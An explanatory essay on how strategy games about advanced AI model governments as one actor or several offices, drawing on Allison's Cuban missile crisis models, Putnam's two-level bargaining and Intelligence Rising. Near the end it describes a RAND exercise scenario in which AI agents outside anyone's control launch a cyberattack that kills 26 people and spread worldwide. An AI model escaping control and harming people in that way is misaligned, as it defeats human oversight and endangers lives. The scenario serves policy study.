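# Bureaucratic friction and domestic politics in strategy games about advanced AI

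## What does it mean to play a government as several people?

In strategy games about advanced AI, people play decision-makers in governments and companies, and their choices move a scenario forward. Designers also call these games tabletop exercises or wargames, though many involve little fighting. Researchers, companies and universities use them to think through unprecedented situations, such as a race between the United States and China to build AI that could transform a whole economy. In some games, one player or one team acting together represents an entire state, while others have a divided state, which is shared by several players with different offices or interests, such as a president, a defence secretary, the heads of security agencies and sometimes a company. Bureaucratic friction is the delay, dispute or contradiction that arises because several offices share a decision.

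If one person plays the United States, deciding whether to take over a leading AI company might take five minutes. The player weighs the gains, such as control over a technology with military uses, against the drawbacks, such as researchers quitting, then picks the better option and announces it.

Now suppose four people share the decision. The president wants control of the company but also wants to win the next election. The defence secretary wants the company's models for the armed forces and does not much care who owns the shares. A regulator responsible for safety testing fears that a project under military control would escape inspection. The company's chief executive can offer the president a partnership and the defence secretary early access, and can threaten both with a lawsuit. The four may still agree on a takeover, or they may end up with a minority stake, a supply contract or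 nothing at all. China continues to act while they negotiate.

The example is close to real politics. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), President Donald Trump said in June 2026 that the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. By October the journalist Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), was calling for full public ownership. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which opposes such control, lists the usual grounds for it: safety, security, protecting jobs and sharing wealth. Officials who favour control on different grounds could still disagree about what to do, since a fund that shares out profits would not improve military security.

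### How a strategy game runs

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States have developed since 2018, uses the usual mechanics. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 sessions that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In the standard form, four teams play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years.

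In a turn, the teams first negotiate. Each team then commits to two policy actions, which its players write in their own words, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. No team knows what the others have chosen, and a team may keep its policy actions or its research secret. The facilitator, who runs the game, then decides the outcome, sometimes using dice. Players learn the results of their own secret actions in private. The limit of two actions makes attention scarce, because a government that uses one on a takeover has only one left for everything else.

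The facilitator has a great deal of power. If a player writes "nationalise Microsoft", the facilitator decides the result by judging what would happen if a real government tried it. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes one safeguard. In a discussion at the end, the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden and the players record where they disagree with the rulings.

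Putting several people on a team does not by itself divide the state. Teams in Intelligence Rising usually had two or three members, who shared one pool of resources and submitted one set of actions. They could disagree, but none had a separate office to defend. Avin and colleagues ran one game with three players, as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Another had eight roles: a president and a defence chief for each of two states, and a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory for each of two companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Even with separate roles, the rules determine how far the state is divided. A defence chief who controls forces or information that the president needs can bargain, but one who can only advise must leave the decision to the president.

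### The state as one decision-maker

A unitary actor is a state treated as one decision-maker with one consistent ranking of outcomes. No government fits this description, but analysts have good reasons for using it.

Treating a state as a single actor requires little information. An analyst who knows a state's goals and options can estimate what it will do without knowing who attended which meeting. The analyst can also predict that the state will become less likely to choose an option if that option would do it more harm. Much of the theory of nuclear deterrence depends on this assumption. When each side can retaliate after absorbing a first strike, striking first would lead to the attacker's own destruction, so a state that ranks outcomes consistently will not do it. Payoff models in game theory need the same assumption because they give each player a single number for every combination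 of choices.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that analysts often treat a government as a single actor without noticing. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1969) found that historians and strategists who otherwise had little in common all explained an event by naming a goal that would have made it a sensible choice for the nation. An earlier version of the paper, Allison (1968), calls this way of talking "a productive shorthand" but adds that it hides the large organisations and political actors who make policy. Allison compares the analyst to someone who watches chess moves on a screen without seeing who makes them. The moves might come from one player with a plan, as the viewer would naturally assume, but they might also come from a loose alliance in which each member moves its own pieces by a fixed routine, or from several players who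 bargain over every move.

### Three explanations of one blockade

Allison tested these possibilities by explaining a single decision three times. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy gathered a group of advisers, who considered options from doing nothing to invading. After a week, he chose a naval blockade of the island.

In the first explanation, the United States acted as a single rational actor and chose the blockade because it was the best option. A blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. It left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether his ships would turn back. Any clash would take place in the Caribbean, where the US Navy was far stronger, and the United States could still take harsher steps later.

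The second treats the decision as the output of organisational routines. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. They left the details to the Air Force, whose planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed bombing missile sites, storage depots, airports and the guns facing the American base at Guantanamo. US manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to make heavy bombing necessary and so helped to rule out the limited strike Kennedy had wanted. In the second week, a closer look showed that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days. Planners then worked out a limited strike, which was added to the options under consideration, but by then the blockade was in place.

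In the third explanation, the blockade results from bargaining among officials. Kennedy had publicly promised to act if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away, so he had to respond. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, at first thought that the missiles changed little. Once it was clear that the president would insist on a strong response, McNamara settled on the blockade as the mildest one available. The president's brother Robert Kennedy opposed a surprise attack on moral grounds, and the president's close aide Theodore Sorensen sided with them. These were the advisers Kennedy trusted most. The military chiefs and the director of the CIA, whom he trusted less, supported an air strike. Robert Kennedy later said that if six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have blown up.

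That remark is the best argument for dividing a state among several players in a game. If the outcome depended on who held which office and whom the president trusted, a single player with a list of national goals could not reproduce it. Allison prefers the word "player" to "role" because a role suggests an actor reciting fixed lines, whereas officials bring their own temperaments, debts and commitments. He also repeats the saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit, but that claim needs its own evidence.

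Games that divide a government among several players capture the bargaining explanation of government behavior much better than the explanation based on routines. Four people at a table will bargain without prompting, but none of them plays the routines of an organization like the Air Force. Unless the facilitator deliberately supplies a misleading estimate or a plan that does not fit the situation, the government's departments carry out orders perfectly.

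Allison's scheme has had serious critics. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the internal logic of the three models and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein's review of the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's article, contends that the book neither explains the crisis nor repairs some of the original's conceptual problems. Allison himself had described the models as ways of generating hypotheses more than of testing them. That may be enough for a game designer, who needs a list of the places where a decision can go wrong, but predicting how often it will go wrong there requires more than Allison provides.

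### Agencies, ratifiers and companies

Discussions of "domestic politics" in these games often conflate three kinds of division, which differ in who could end the dispute.

When executive agencies disagree, they still answer to the same leader. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, an intelligence committee decided on 4 October 1962 to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place on 14 October. In those ten days, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, and the CIA and the Air Force fought over whose pilots should fly. They all worked for Kennedy, who could have settled the dispute with an order. Such disputes cause delays and last as long as the leader is busy elsewhere or does not know about them.

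A leader cannot give orders to legislatures, courts or voters. A president who wants to buy an AI company may need money from Congress, a judge may block the purchase, and an election may leave the decision to someone else. In Intelligence Rising, the American government faces an election every two turns, decided by a dice roll that is adjusted for conditions such as unrest or the state of the economy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed US teams using their scarce actions purely to win elections. When the decision is an international agreement, the same domestic constraint also affects negotiations with other countries, a situation that theorists call two-level bargaining.

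A state bargains differently with a company, because the company is not part of the government and owns something the government wants. Neither side commands the other, so they trade. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that American teams often had to offer something, such as favourable regulation, in return for the company's cooperation. When the two sides formed a partnership late in the game, the company often kept the final say over whether to deploy the most advanced system.

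All three can appear in one decision. In the takeover example, the defence secretary and the regulator represent agencies in dispute, the president's worry about the election comes from voters, and the chief executive represents a company in the bargaining. Merging them distorts the result. Intelligence Rising's facilitators, for example, sometimes handled a company's lawsuit against nationalisation as a contest of "soft power" between the government team and the company team. The ruling then depended on the two teams' relative power, whereas a real judge might rule for the weaker side because the statute requires it.

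### Does the friction belong to the world or to the game?

Suppose that the four players fail to agree and the takeover collapses. The players may have run into real obstacles that make decisions like this hard for governments. Or the collapse may be an artifact, produced by the game's rules, roles or players rather than by anything in the situation it represents.

People who trust games can point to cases where play led to something that mattered outside the game. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that did much of the early work on political gaming, traces the "hotline" between Washington and Moscow to one of its own games. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* dates that game to 1961, a year before the Cuban missile crisis. This shows that a game can expose a gap that officials had overlooked. It is weaker evidence that disputes in a game resemble disputes in a government,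 since an unrealistic exercise can still produce a good idea.

One reason to be suspicious of how these games portray governments is that the portrayal depends on the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that even American participants in Intelligence Rising struggled to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. How much an election disrupted the game usually depended on how the players portrayed the new president, so a different group could have produced a different American government from the same rules. The rules also affect the portrayal. An American team that tried to nationalise a company could face extra checks, one representing opposition in Congress and another representing the company's legal challenge. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators varied in how they resolved nationalisation, and that the people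 running the sessions had also designed the game and written up the results. If takeovers in America look difficult in the game, that is partly because its designers expected them to be difficult.

*Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts how Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued over the value of crisis games in a series of internal RAND drafts in 1964. Levine worried that readers would mistake the results for evidence, while Schelling defended the method. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) used three games to examine how a game's structure affects decisions, and how those decisions compare with the ones people make in real crises.

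These are separate questions, and a designer can answer only one of them by playing the game. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) presents a game whose key variables could change from one run to the next, so that researchers could replay it and compare the results. A designer could likewise play the takeover several times with the check for Congress and several times without it. If the takeovers fail only when the check is present, the check caused the failures.

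Even then, the failures might not be artifacts, because the check may describe Congress accurately. Avin and colleagues met the same difficulty in another part of their game. Players who faced a long list of research projects often chose at random or took the first that seemed good enough. The designers judged this "to some extent an artefact of the game mechanics" but thought it might also capture a real problem, since fast progress in AI could overwhelm real decision-makers in the same way. Replaying the game can show how much a rule that makes American takeovers hard affects the results, but checking whether the rule is accurate requires looking at how Congress and the courts have treated actual attempts to take control of private companies.

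## What does a model with one player per state leave out?

The simplest model of a race to build advanced AI has two players, state A and state B, and each chooses once whether to restrain its AI development or race ahead. It leaves out Congress, the courts and any company that can sue. In this table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. A higher number means an outcome that the player prefers.

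| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The usual remedy is to make cheating less rewarding. If inspections and penalties cut the payoff for racing against a restrained rival from 4 to 2, a state that expects the other to hold back will hold back too.

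The table depends on three assumptions about how each state works internally. First, each government has a single ranking of the four outcomes, represented by the numbers in the table. Second, each government's choice takes effect in full, so an order to restrain stops work in every laboratory. Third, each leader can commit the state, so the leader may break a promise, but a legislature, a court or the next president never breaks it first.

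Recent analyses of AI agreements add much to this table but keep one player per state. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long two countries could sustain a pause in frontier AI when either might secretly resume. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats late catches up faster than one that cheats early. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader when the pause begins, but only 5.74 months two years later. As warning time shrinks, deterring a cheat takes more monitoring. At month 18.9 the warning time falls to 6.89 months, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. Halving the price of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. The calculation can be this precise partly because it takes each country's payoffs as given.

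*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* takes a similar approach to the decision to join a treaty.

The 2025 paper is about controls built into AI chips. It models joining as one more round of a cooperate-or-defect game. Joining can be worthwhile even for a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, if it considers a race dangerous enough and does not value victory too highly. If the leading state still refuses, the one behind can offer concessions.

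In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between China and the NATO states to cap the computing power used to train models, and asks when they should relax the cap. Finke assumes that the signatories share the same beliefs about risks and benefits, but recognises that companies with money at stake would work to meet the conditions for lifting the cap, whether or not AI had become safe.

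### A government without a ranking

Suppose three offices of one government must decide whether to nationalise a leading AI company, license it or leave it alone.

| Office | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Nationalise | License | Leave alone |
| Regulator | License | Leave alone | Nationalise |
| Industry ministry | Leave alone | Nationalise | License |

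Each ranking makes sense by itself. The security agency wants as much control as it can get. The regulator wants the right to inspect and fears losing it if the state owns the company. The industry ministry would most like the company to stay free of government interference. Its second choice is state ownership, because that brings public money, while a licence would only add paperwork.

The offices now vote on the options two at a time. The security agency and the industry ministry prefer nationalising the company to licensing it. The security agency and the regulator prefer licensing it to leaving it alone. But the regulator and the industry ministry prefer leaving it alone to nationalising it. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern known as a Condorcet cycle. No payoff model can represent this government's preferences, because nationalising would need a higher payoff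 than licensing, licensing a higher payoff than leaving the company alone, and leaving it alone a higher payoff than nationalising.

The decision then depends on the order of the votes. If the offices first compare nationalising the company with licensing it, and then compare the winner with leaving it alone, they leave it alone. If they start with a different pair, the result changes, because the option that enters last always wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the policy, as long as everyone votes sincerely.

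An office that thinks ahead can upset this plan. The security agency can see that nationalising would win the first vote but lose the second, so the company would be left alone, which is the agency's worst outcome. If it votes for licensing in the first round instead of its favourite, it gets licensing. A foreign analyst would be wrong to take that vote as evidence of what the security agency wanted, or the final policy as evidence of what the state wanted.

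Cycles need an unusual mix of preferences. This one arises only because the industry ministry ranks licensing last, even though licensing gives the government an intermediate amount of control. If the ministry preferred licensing to nationalising, licensing would beat both alternatives. A president with authority over all three offices could also end the cycle by choosing an option. The example shows that a government can lack a consistent ranking, but not that this happens often.

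Disagreement within governments is common. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam cites research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that top decision-makers were divided in half of the international crises they studied. Putnam proposes treating "state" as a plural noun, writing "the state, they" instead of "the state, it".

### Ten units to divide

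Two-level bargaining adds ratifiers to the talks between leaders. A ratifier is a domestic actor whose consent an agreement needs, formally or in practice.

Suppose states A and B are negotiating a limit on training runs, the large computing jobs that produce new AI models. The limit would create gains worth 10 units, and its terms determine how those gains are divided. Without a deal, neither side gets anything. Two equally skilled leaders who answered to nobody would split the gains 5–5.

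Now A's legislature must approve the deal, and it will reject anything that gives A less than 7. B's leader would rather have 3 than nothing, so the split becomes 7–3. A's leader gains 2 units from having less freedom to compromise. A legislature with a minimum of 4 would not have changed the split, because 5–5 already satisfied it.

Next, suppose that B's armed forces also have a veto and insist on at least 5 for B. The two ratifiers together demand 12 units, but there are only 10. No deal is possible, although both leaders would sign at 5–5. An analyst using a model with one player per state would expect agreement, and might then attribute the failure to distrust between the leaders.

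Uncertainty can make negotiations fail even when an acceptable deal exists. Suppose B no longer has a ratifier and makes a single offer, which A must take or leave. B knows that A's legislature needs either 3 or 7, and thinks the two are equally likely.

| B's offer to A | Chance of approval | B's share if approved | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

B does better on average by offering 3, so talks fail half the time. Each failure destroys 10 units that the two states could have shared. A's leader could tell B what the legislature needs, but B has little reason to believe a claim that it needs 7, because a leader whose legislature would settle for 3 also gains by making that claim.

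B's best offer depends on *p*, the probability that the legislature would settle for 3. Offering 3 earns B 7*p* on average and offering 7 earns it 3 for certain, so the two offers are equally good when *p* is 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Just below that figure, B offers 7 and the talks always succeed. Just above it, B offers 3 and they fail about 57 per cent of the time. In a strategy game, B's player might get an estimate of *p* from the facilitator's briefing. If the briefing made A's legislature sound slightly more willing to settle for 3, agreement could go from almost certain to unlikely, even though the legislature itself was the same.

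### Two tables

Putnam pictures a national leader sitting at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic legislators, agencies, interest groups and political advisers. A move that makes sense at one table may be disastrous at the other. A state's win-set is the set of agreements its ratifiers would accept. In the ten-unit example, A's win-set is every division that gives A at least 7 units, and B's is every division that gives B at least 5. The leaders can agree only where the win-sets overlap.

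Ratification in this sense involves any actor that can stop the agreement from taking effect, not only a parliament that votes on it. A trade union's members can ratify an austerity programme by cooperating or block it by striking. Ratification doesn't require democracy either. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

Ratifiers compare a deal with no deal, not with the best deal they can imagine. Those who lose little when talks fail are harder to satisfy, which makes the win-set smaller. A legislator whose district depends on building data centres, for instance, might be content if talks on limiting training runs failed. Voting rules also affect the size of the win-set. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one that a clear majority supports.

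#### Promises that a leader cannot keep

Putnam distinguishes between two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a government cheats when it could have kept its word, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In involuntary defection, a leader cannot keep a promise because ratification fails. In the Kennedy Round trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule, but Congress refused. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Sato, similarly failed to keep a promise to President Richard Nixon on textiles. A US president who promised China more AI chips could have the same problem if Congress tightened export controls.

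When a government breaks an agreement, the other side may not be able to tell whether it cheated or couldn't get the votes to comply, since a government that cheats has an incentive to blame its legislature. Players in a strategy game face the same problem when a rival breaks an agreement. The two cases need different remedies, because inspections can catch cheating and penalties can deter it, but neither gives a president who wants to comply the missing votes.

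A's domestic politics can change B's best choice in the race-or-restrain table. Suppose inspections still cut the payoff for cheating to 2, and let *k* be the probability that A's promise of restraint survives A's own politics. If B restrains, it gets 3 when the promise holds and 0 when it fails, an average of 3*k*. If B races, it gets 2 when the promise holds and 1 when it fails, an average of 1 + *k*. B does better by restraining only if *k* is above one half. If the promise must survive a court case and a budget vote, with an independent three-in-four chance each time, it survives both 56 per cent of the time, so B restrains. Adding an election with the same odds lowers the figure to 42 per cent, so B races even if A's leader is sincere.

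#### Buying the missing votes

A side payment is a benefit that someone gives a reluctant party in return for its support. President Jimmy Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects, among other inducements, to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. Putnam notes that the value of such a payment depends on how much it improves the chance of ratification, so a small favour to a swing voter can be worth more than a large benefit to the whole country.

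This can break the deadlock in which A's legislature wants 7 and B's armed forces want 5. Suppose B can make a concession that reduces its own gains by 1 but that A's legislature values at 3, perhaps by opening a market to an industry that matters to key legislators. If the leaders divide the original gains 4–6, the concession raises the deal's value to A's legislature to 7 and leaves B with 5, so both ratifiers approve. An analyst who added up only national gains might overlook this deal, because it works by giving a particular group something it values unusually highly.

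#### When division helps

Domestic disputes can also make agreements easier. Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of national output, Japan promised to pursue 7 per cent growth, and Carter promised to lift American oil price controls by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not get it past opponents at home. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public while he "let himself be pushed" towards a stimulus he privately favoured. American negotiators occasionally asked other governments to press the United States harder on oil imports.

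Putnam concludes that the policies would probably not have gone ahead at that time and scale without the summit, but acknowledges that this is hard to establish. Putnam also uses Bonn to introduce the theory, so the case is better as an illustration than as a test.

A numerical example from the same article shows how division within a country can help its negotiator reach a deal. Suppose there are two possible deals, X and Y. Of the country's ratifiers, 45 per cent would accept only X, 45 per cent would accept only Y, and 10 per cent would accept either. Both deals can win 55 per cent of the vote, so the negotiator has two chances of finding a deal the other country will accept. If 90 per cent would accept only X, the country is more united but would ratify only that deal.

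That result depends on majority voting. If each large faction had a veto, the supporters of X would block Y, the supporters of Y would block X, and no deal could pass. This helps reconcile Putnam's argument with the research that Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse describe, which indicates that agreements are harder to reach when leaders face many domestic groups that have different preferences and can block a deal. A game designer who gives every official a veto therefore removes one of the ways disagreement can help a negotiator.

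Leaders also have interests of their own. By Putnam's account, perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson, the American negotiator, refused them and so blocked a deal that was inside the win-set.

### Does having less freedom help a negotiator?

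Three decades before Putnam, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain power by giving up the freedom to concede. A's legislature had this effect when it raised A's share from 5 to 7.

Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, which is over their limit, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling saw the same logic in diplomacy. If a law limits what American negotiators can accept, and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change it, foreign governments know that the negotiators cannot concede more.

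Schelling discusses the tactic's weaknesses. The other side has to know about the commitment and believe it. Both sides may commit themselves to incompatible positions, as the ratifiers who demanded 7 and 5 did. The seller can also pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet, much as a foreign government can lobby the legislature directly.

Political scientists later built formal models to find out when the claim holds. The answer depends largely on who knows what the ratifiers want. If A's leader knows that the legislature needs 7, the leader turns down B's offer of 3 and the talks end. If A's leader doesn't know either, the leader may sign a deal that the legislature then rejects. Iida (1993), in *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?*, found that domestic constraints do not make ratification difficult when only the foreign side lacks information, but that ratification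 can fail when information is incomplete at home. Iida (1996), in *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, likewise treats uncertainty about domestic preferences as crucial to explaining why ratification fails.

A constraint can help a negotiator on average even if it risks blocking a deal. In the single-offer game, A would have to accept almost anything without a legislature, so B could offer close to nothing. With a legislature that is equally likely to require 3 or 7, A gets 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.5. In Iida's 1993 model, too, constrained negotiators may do better on average despite the danger of failure.

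The ratifier's effect on bargaining also depends on how hawkish it is. *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (Milner and Rosendorff, 1997) found that, without elections, a hawkish legislature strengthens the negotiator only if it is not too hawkish. It also found that when an election leaves the executive unsure what the legislature will want, deeper divisions in government make ratification failure more likely and weaken the executive's influence over the foreign country, which is the opposite of what Schelling predicted.

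Elections can constrain a leader even if no legislature votes on the deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models hawkish leaders who may reject deals that would benefit both sides, because voters choose candidates with future bargaining in mind. In extreme cases, these leaders accept worse deals than doves would. *Re-election and Renegotiation* models a government that might lose office during negotiations, leaving its successor to start from any deal already made. The prospect of a new government can help the talks succeed or cause them to fail.

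Both sides usually have domestic constraints. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) found that a negotiator with a strong constraint gains at the expense of one with a weak or moderate constraint, much as Schelling would expect. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen, and delay can leave both sides worse off than if neither had been constrained.

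A leader may even choose to create a constraint. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, finds that a negotiator would surprisingly often give another official a veto, partly because doing so conveys information to the foreign government. The negotiator does not grant the veto when that government is unsure of the negotiator's preferences and the official's views are too extreme. A president in a strategy game might therefore have good reason to let a hawkish defence secretary block a deal, but can do this only if the rules allow the president to grant a veto.

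Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that many of these models assume a ratifier only compares the proposed deal with no deal. Under that assumption, a legislature that would accept anything above zero has no effect. But a real legislature might reject a deal worth 5 in the hope of getting one worth 6 next month. Humphreys models ratifiers who can do this and finds that, when having no deal is harmful, they help their negotiator under a wide range of conditions, except when negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide. Mo (1994), in *The Logic of 2-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions*, had earlier found similar effects when domestic players could reject one offer in anticipation of another. Strategy games often have too few turns for this kind of waiting, since a legislature that rejects a treaty on the last turn will not get another offer.

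Actual negotiations give the claim some support. Meunier and co-authors studied trade talks between the European Union and the United States, and attributed the EU's frequent successes to the bargaining power that its institutions give its negotiators. However, trade officials deal with the same partners repeatedly and can learn what each side's ratifiers will accept. Negotiators of the first major agreement to limit AI would have much less of that experience, and the formal results suggest that a constraint is least dependable as a source of bargaining power when the other side has to guess what ratifiers will accept.

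### How much a simpler model can absorb

Defenders of payoff models can answer much of this by including domestic friction in the payoffs. Suppose inspections have cut the payoff for cheating to 2, and A's president would lose political support worth 2 units by signing a limit. A's payoff from mutual restraint then falls from 3 to 1, so A races. The model now predicts the failure with only two players.

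A model with one player per state can also represent uncertainty about a ratifier. If a single decision-maker with a secret minimum of 3 or 7 replaces A's legislature, B's calculation does not change. B still offers 3, talks still fail half the time, and the break-even probability is still 3/7. An observer who knew only how often the talks failed could not tell whether A had a legislature.

The divided version is worth its extra complexity because it can explain more outcomes. In it, a leader can sign a deal that then fails at home, and a rival can save a deal by winning over a few legislators. The two leaders also share an interest in getting the agreement ratified, so each may try to make the other more popular.

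Putting friction into the payoffs works best if domestic politics is settled before the international bargaining begins, because an analyst could then work out what each country's politics would allow and use that as an input. Putnam argues that this shortcut fails when foreign pressure changes opinion at home, as it did before the Bonn summit. He expects such pressure to persuade more often between countries with close relations, and to provoke a backlash more often when it comes from an adversary. By that reasoning, Chinese pressure on Washington over AI would be less likely to help American supporters of a deal than allied pressure over oil was in 1978.

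Game theory can represent divisions within a state. The models by Iida, Mo, Milner and Rosendorff, and Tarar do this by including more players. The cycle among the three offices can also be modeled as a game once an analyst specifies who votes, in what order and with how much foresight. The analyst must choose how many players to include, and each one adds preferences and beliefs to estimate. Putnam accepts that at some point breaking a state into further parts stops being worthwhile.

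Adding even one ratifier to an AI agreement could change when cooperation breaks down. Under Gan's test, cooperation fails if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the pause. If a legislature had to approve the spending and gained less from the pause than the country as a whole, its smaller gain would set the limit. Cooperation would then break down before month 18.9, even with the same technology, monitoring and total gains for the two countries.

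## Who gets a seat in games about advanced AI?

Adding players to a game, like adding ratifiers to a bargaining model, makes a government more realistic but harder to handle. In a game, the main difficulty is the extra time. Four teams can form six pairs for private talks, while eight players can form 28. A session of Intelligence Rising lasts only four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, so designers have to leave out most of the people who would shape a real decision or represent them with rules.

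### Two Cold War designs

Game designers in the 1950s had already tried representing the state as both united and divided. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), by the RAND social scientists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, describes the organisation's early political games. A player or small team, often made up of specialists on the country, acted for each government, and referees ruled on whether moves were possible. A separate role called "Nature" introduced events that no government controlled, such as the death of a leader, a famine or a popular disturbance. Players therefore encountered domestic politics largely as events announced to them. A government could face a riot, but no player represented the rioters, so it had no one to bargain with or buy off.

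Harold Guetzkow and colleagues at Northwestern University began developing the Inter-Nation Simulation in the late 1950s. They invented countries and gave each one several offices. A central decision-maker had overall responsibility, and an external decision-maker dealt with other countries. Some versions added a head of the armed forces and an opposition leader who wanted the central decision-maker's job.

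Leaders in Guetzkow's game also depended on "validators", the groups whose support kept them in office. Nobody played these groups. A formula calculated their satisfaction from living standards and national security, and the score affected a leader's chance of staying in power. The effect was weaker in countries with high "decision latitude", a number representing how freely a leader could ignore the validators. A designer could raise this number to make a country less like a democracy and more like a dictatorship, without adding players.

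Games about AI still combine these methods. A few offices get players, and the facilitator, the dice or a written scenario covers everyone else.

### How Intelligence Rising lost its offices

At first, players of Intelligence Rising chose their own roles. Over about 30 games, Avin and colleagues tried out roles for officials from the executive, the armed forces, the diplomatic service, health and government research. They also tried roles for companies, universities, advocacy groups, the European Union and the United Nations. Sometimes the facilitator met each player for 15 to 30 minutes before the game to work out the role. At other times players heard which roles were available and did their own reading.

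The eight-player version had fixed roles. Each state had a president and a defence chief, and each company had a chief executive and a laboratory head. Each player received one sheet about their character and another about their organisation.

Pairing the offices allows disagreement within every organisation. An American president might want to promise China restraint while the defence secretary wants military AI. Players can also form alliances across organisations, as the heads of rival laboratories did. But officeholders had limited means of acting alone. AI researchers, the game's scarcest resource, belonged to the organisation, so a defence secretary who wanted a secret weapons project would have needed the president to share them.

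The later version kept the four organisations but assigned players to teams instead of individual offices. In *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides introducing the game, the players' "character" is the USA, China, Tencent or Alphabet. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge centre where the game began, describes players as elected officials and their AI advisers, or as chief executives and their executive teams. Teammates may therefore still divide up the jobs, though none represents a separate office.

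The designers also gave each team formal victory conditions, and set conditions under which everyone loses. Teammates therefore have the same payoff in every outcome. They may argue about whether nationalising a company would work, but none of them gains if a teammate's plan fails. Game theory can treat such a team as one player for most purposes, so the United States in the later version is close to a unitary actor, even though two or three people play it.

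A real defence secretary who loses an argument in cabinet can stall, leak or wait for the next president. A player who shares the result with teammates has little reason to do any of these, so the later version leaves much less room than the earlier one for officials who benefit when their own government's policy fails.

Teams let the game accommodate groups of different sizes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that sessions outside conferences usually had 8 to 12 participants, but some had as few as 4 and others as many as 20. A game with eight offices needs eight people, and they need to know the jobs. Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about or can do, but that this was not true for the roles of technology executive or head of an AI laboratory.

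Versions with more players have not restored separate seats for government offices. According to Axios, organisers who have more people add Google or another technology company. *AGI development role playing game*, a variant by someone who had played the original, adds a team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Both additions are outside groups that can put pressure on a government, which is still played by a single team.

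### Who has the final say?

In 2025, RAND began running exercises called Day After AGI. One common definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same scenario. In each, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level meeting that prepares security decisions for the US president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the committee.

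The exercise has two turns and lasts two hours. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. Divided evenly among 16 people, two hours is seven and a half minutes each, before subtracting time for briefings.

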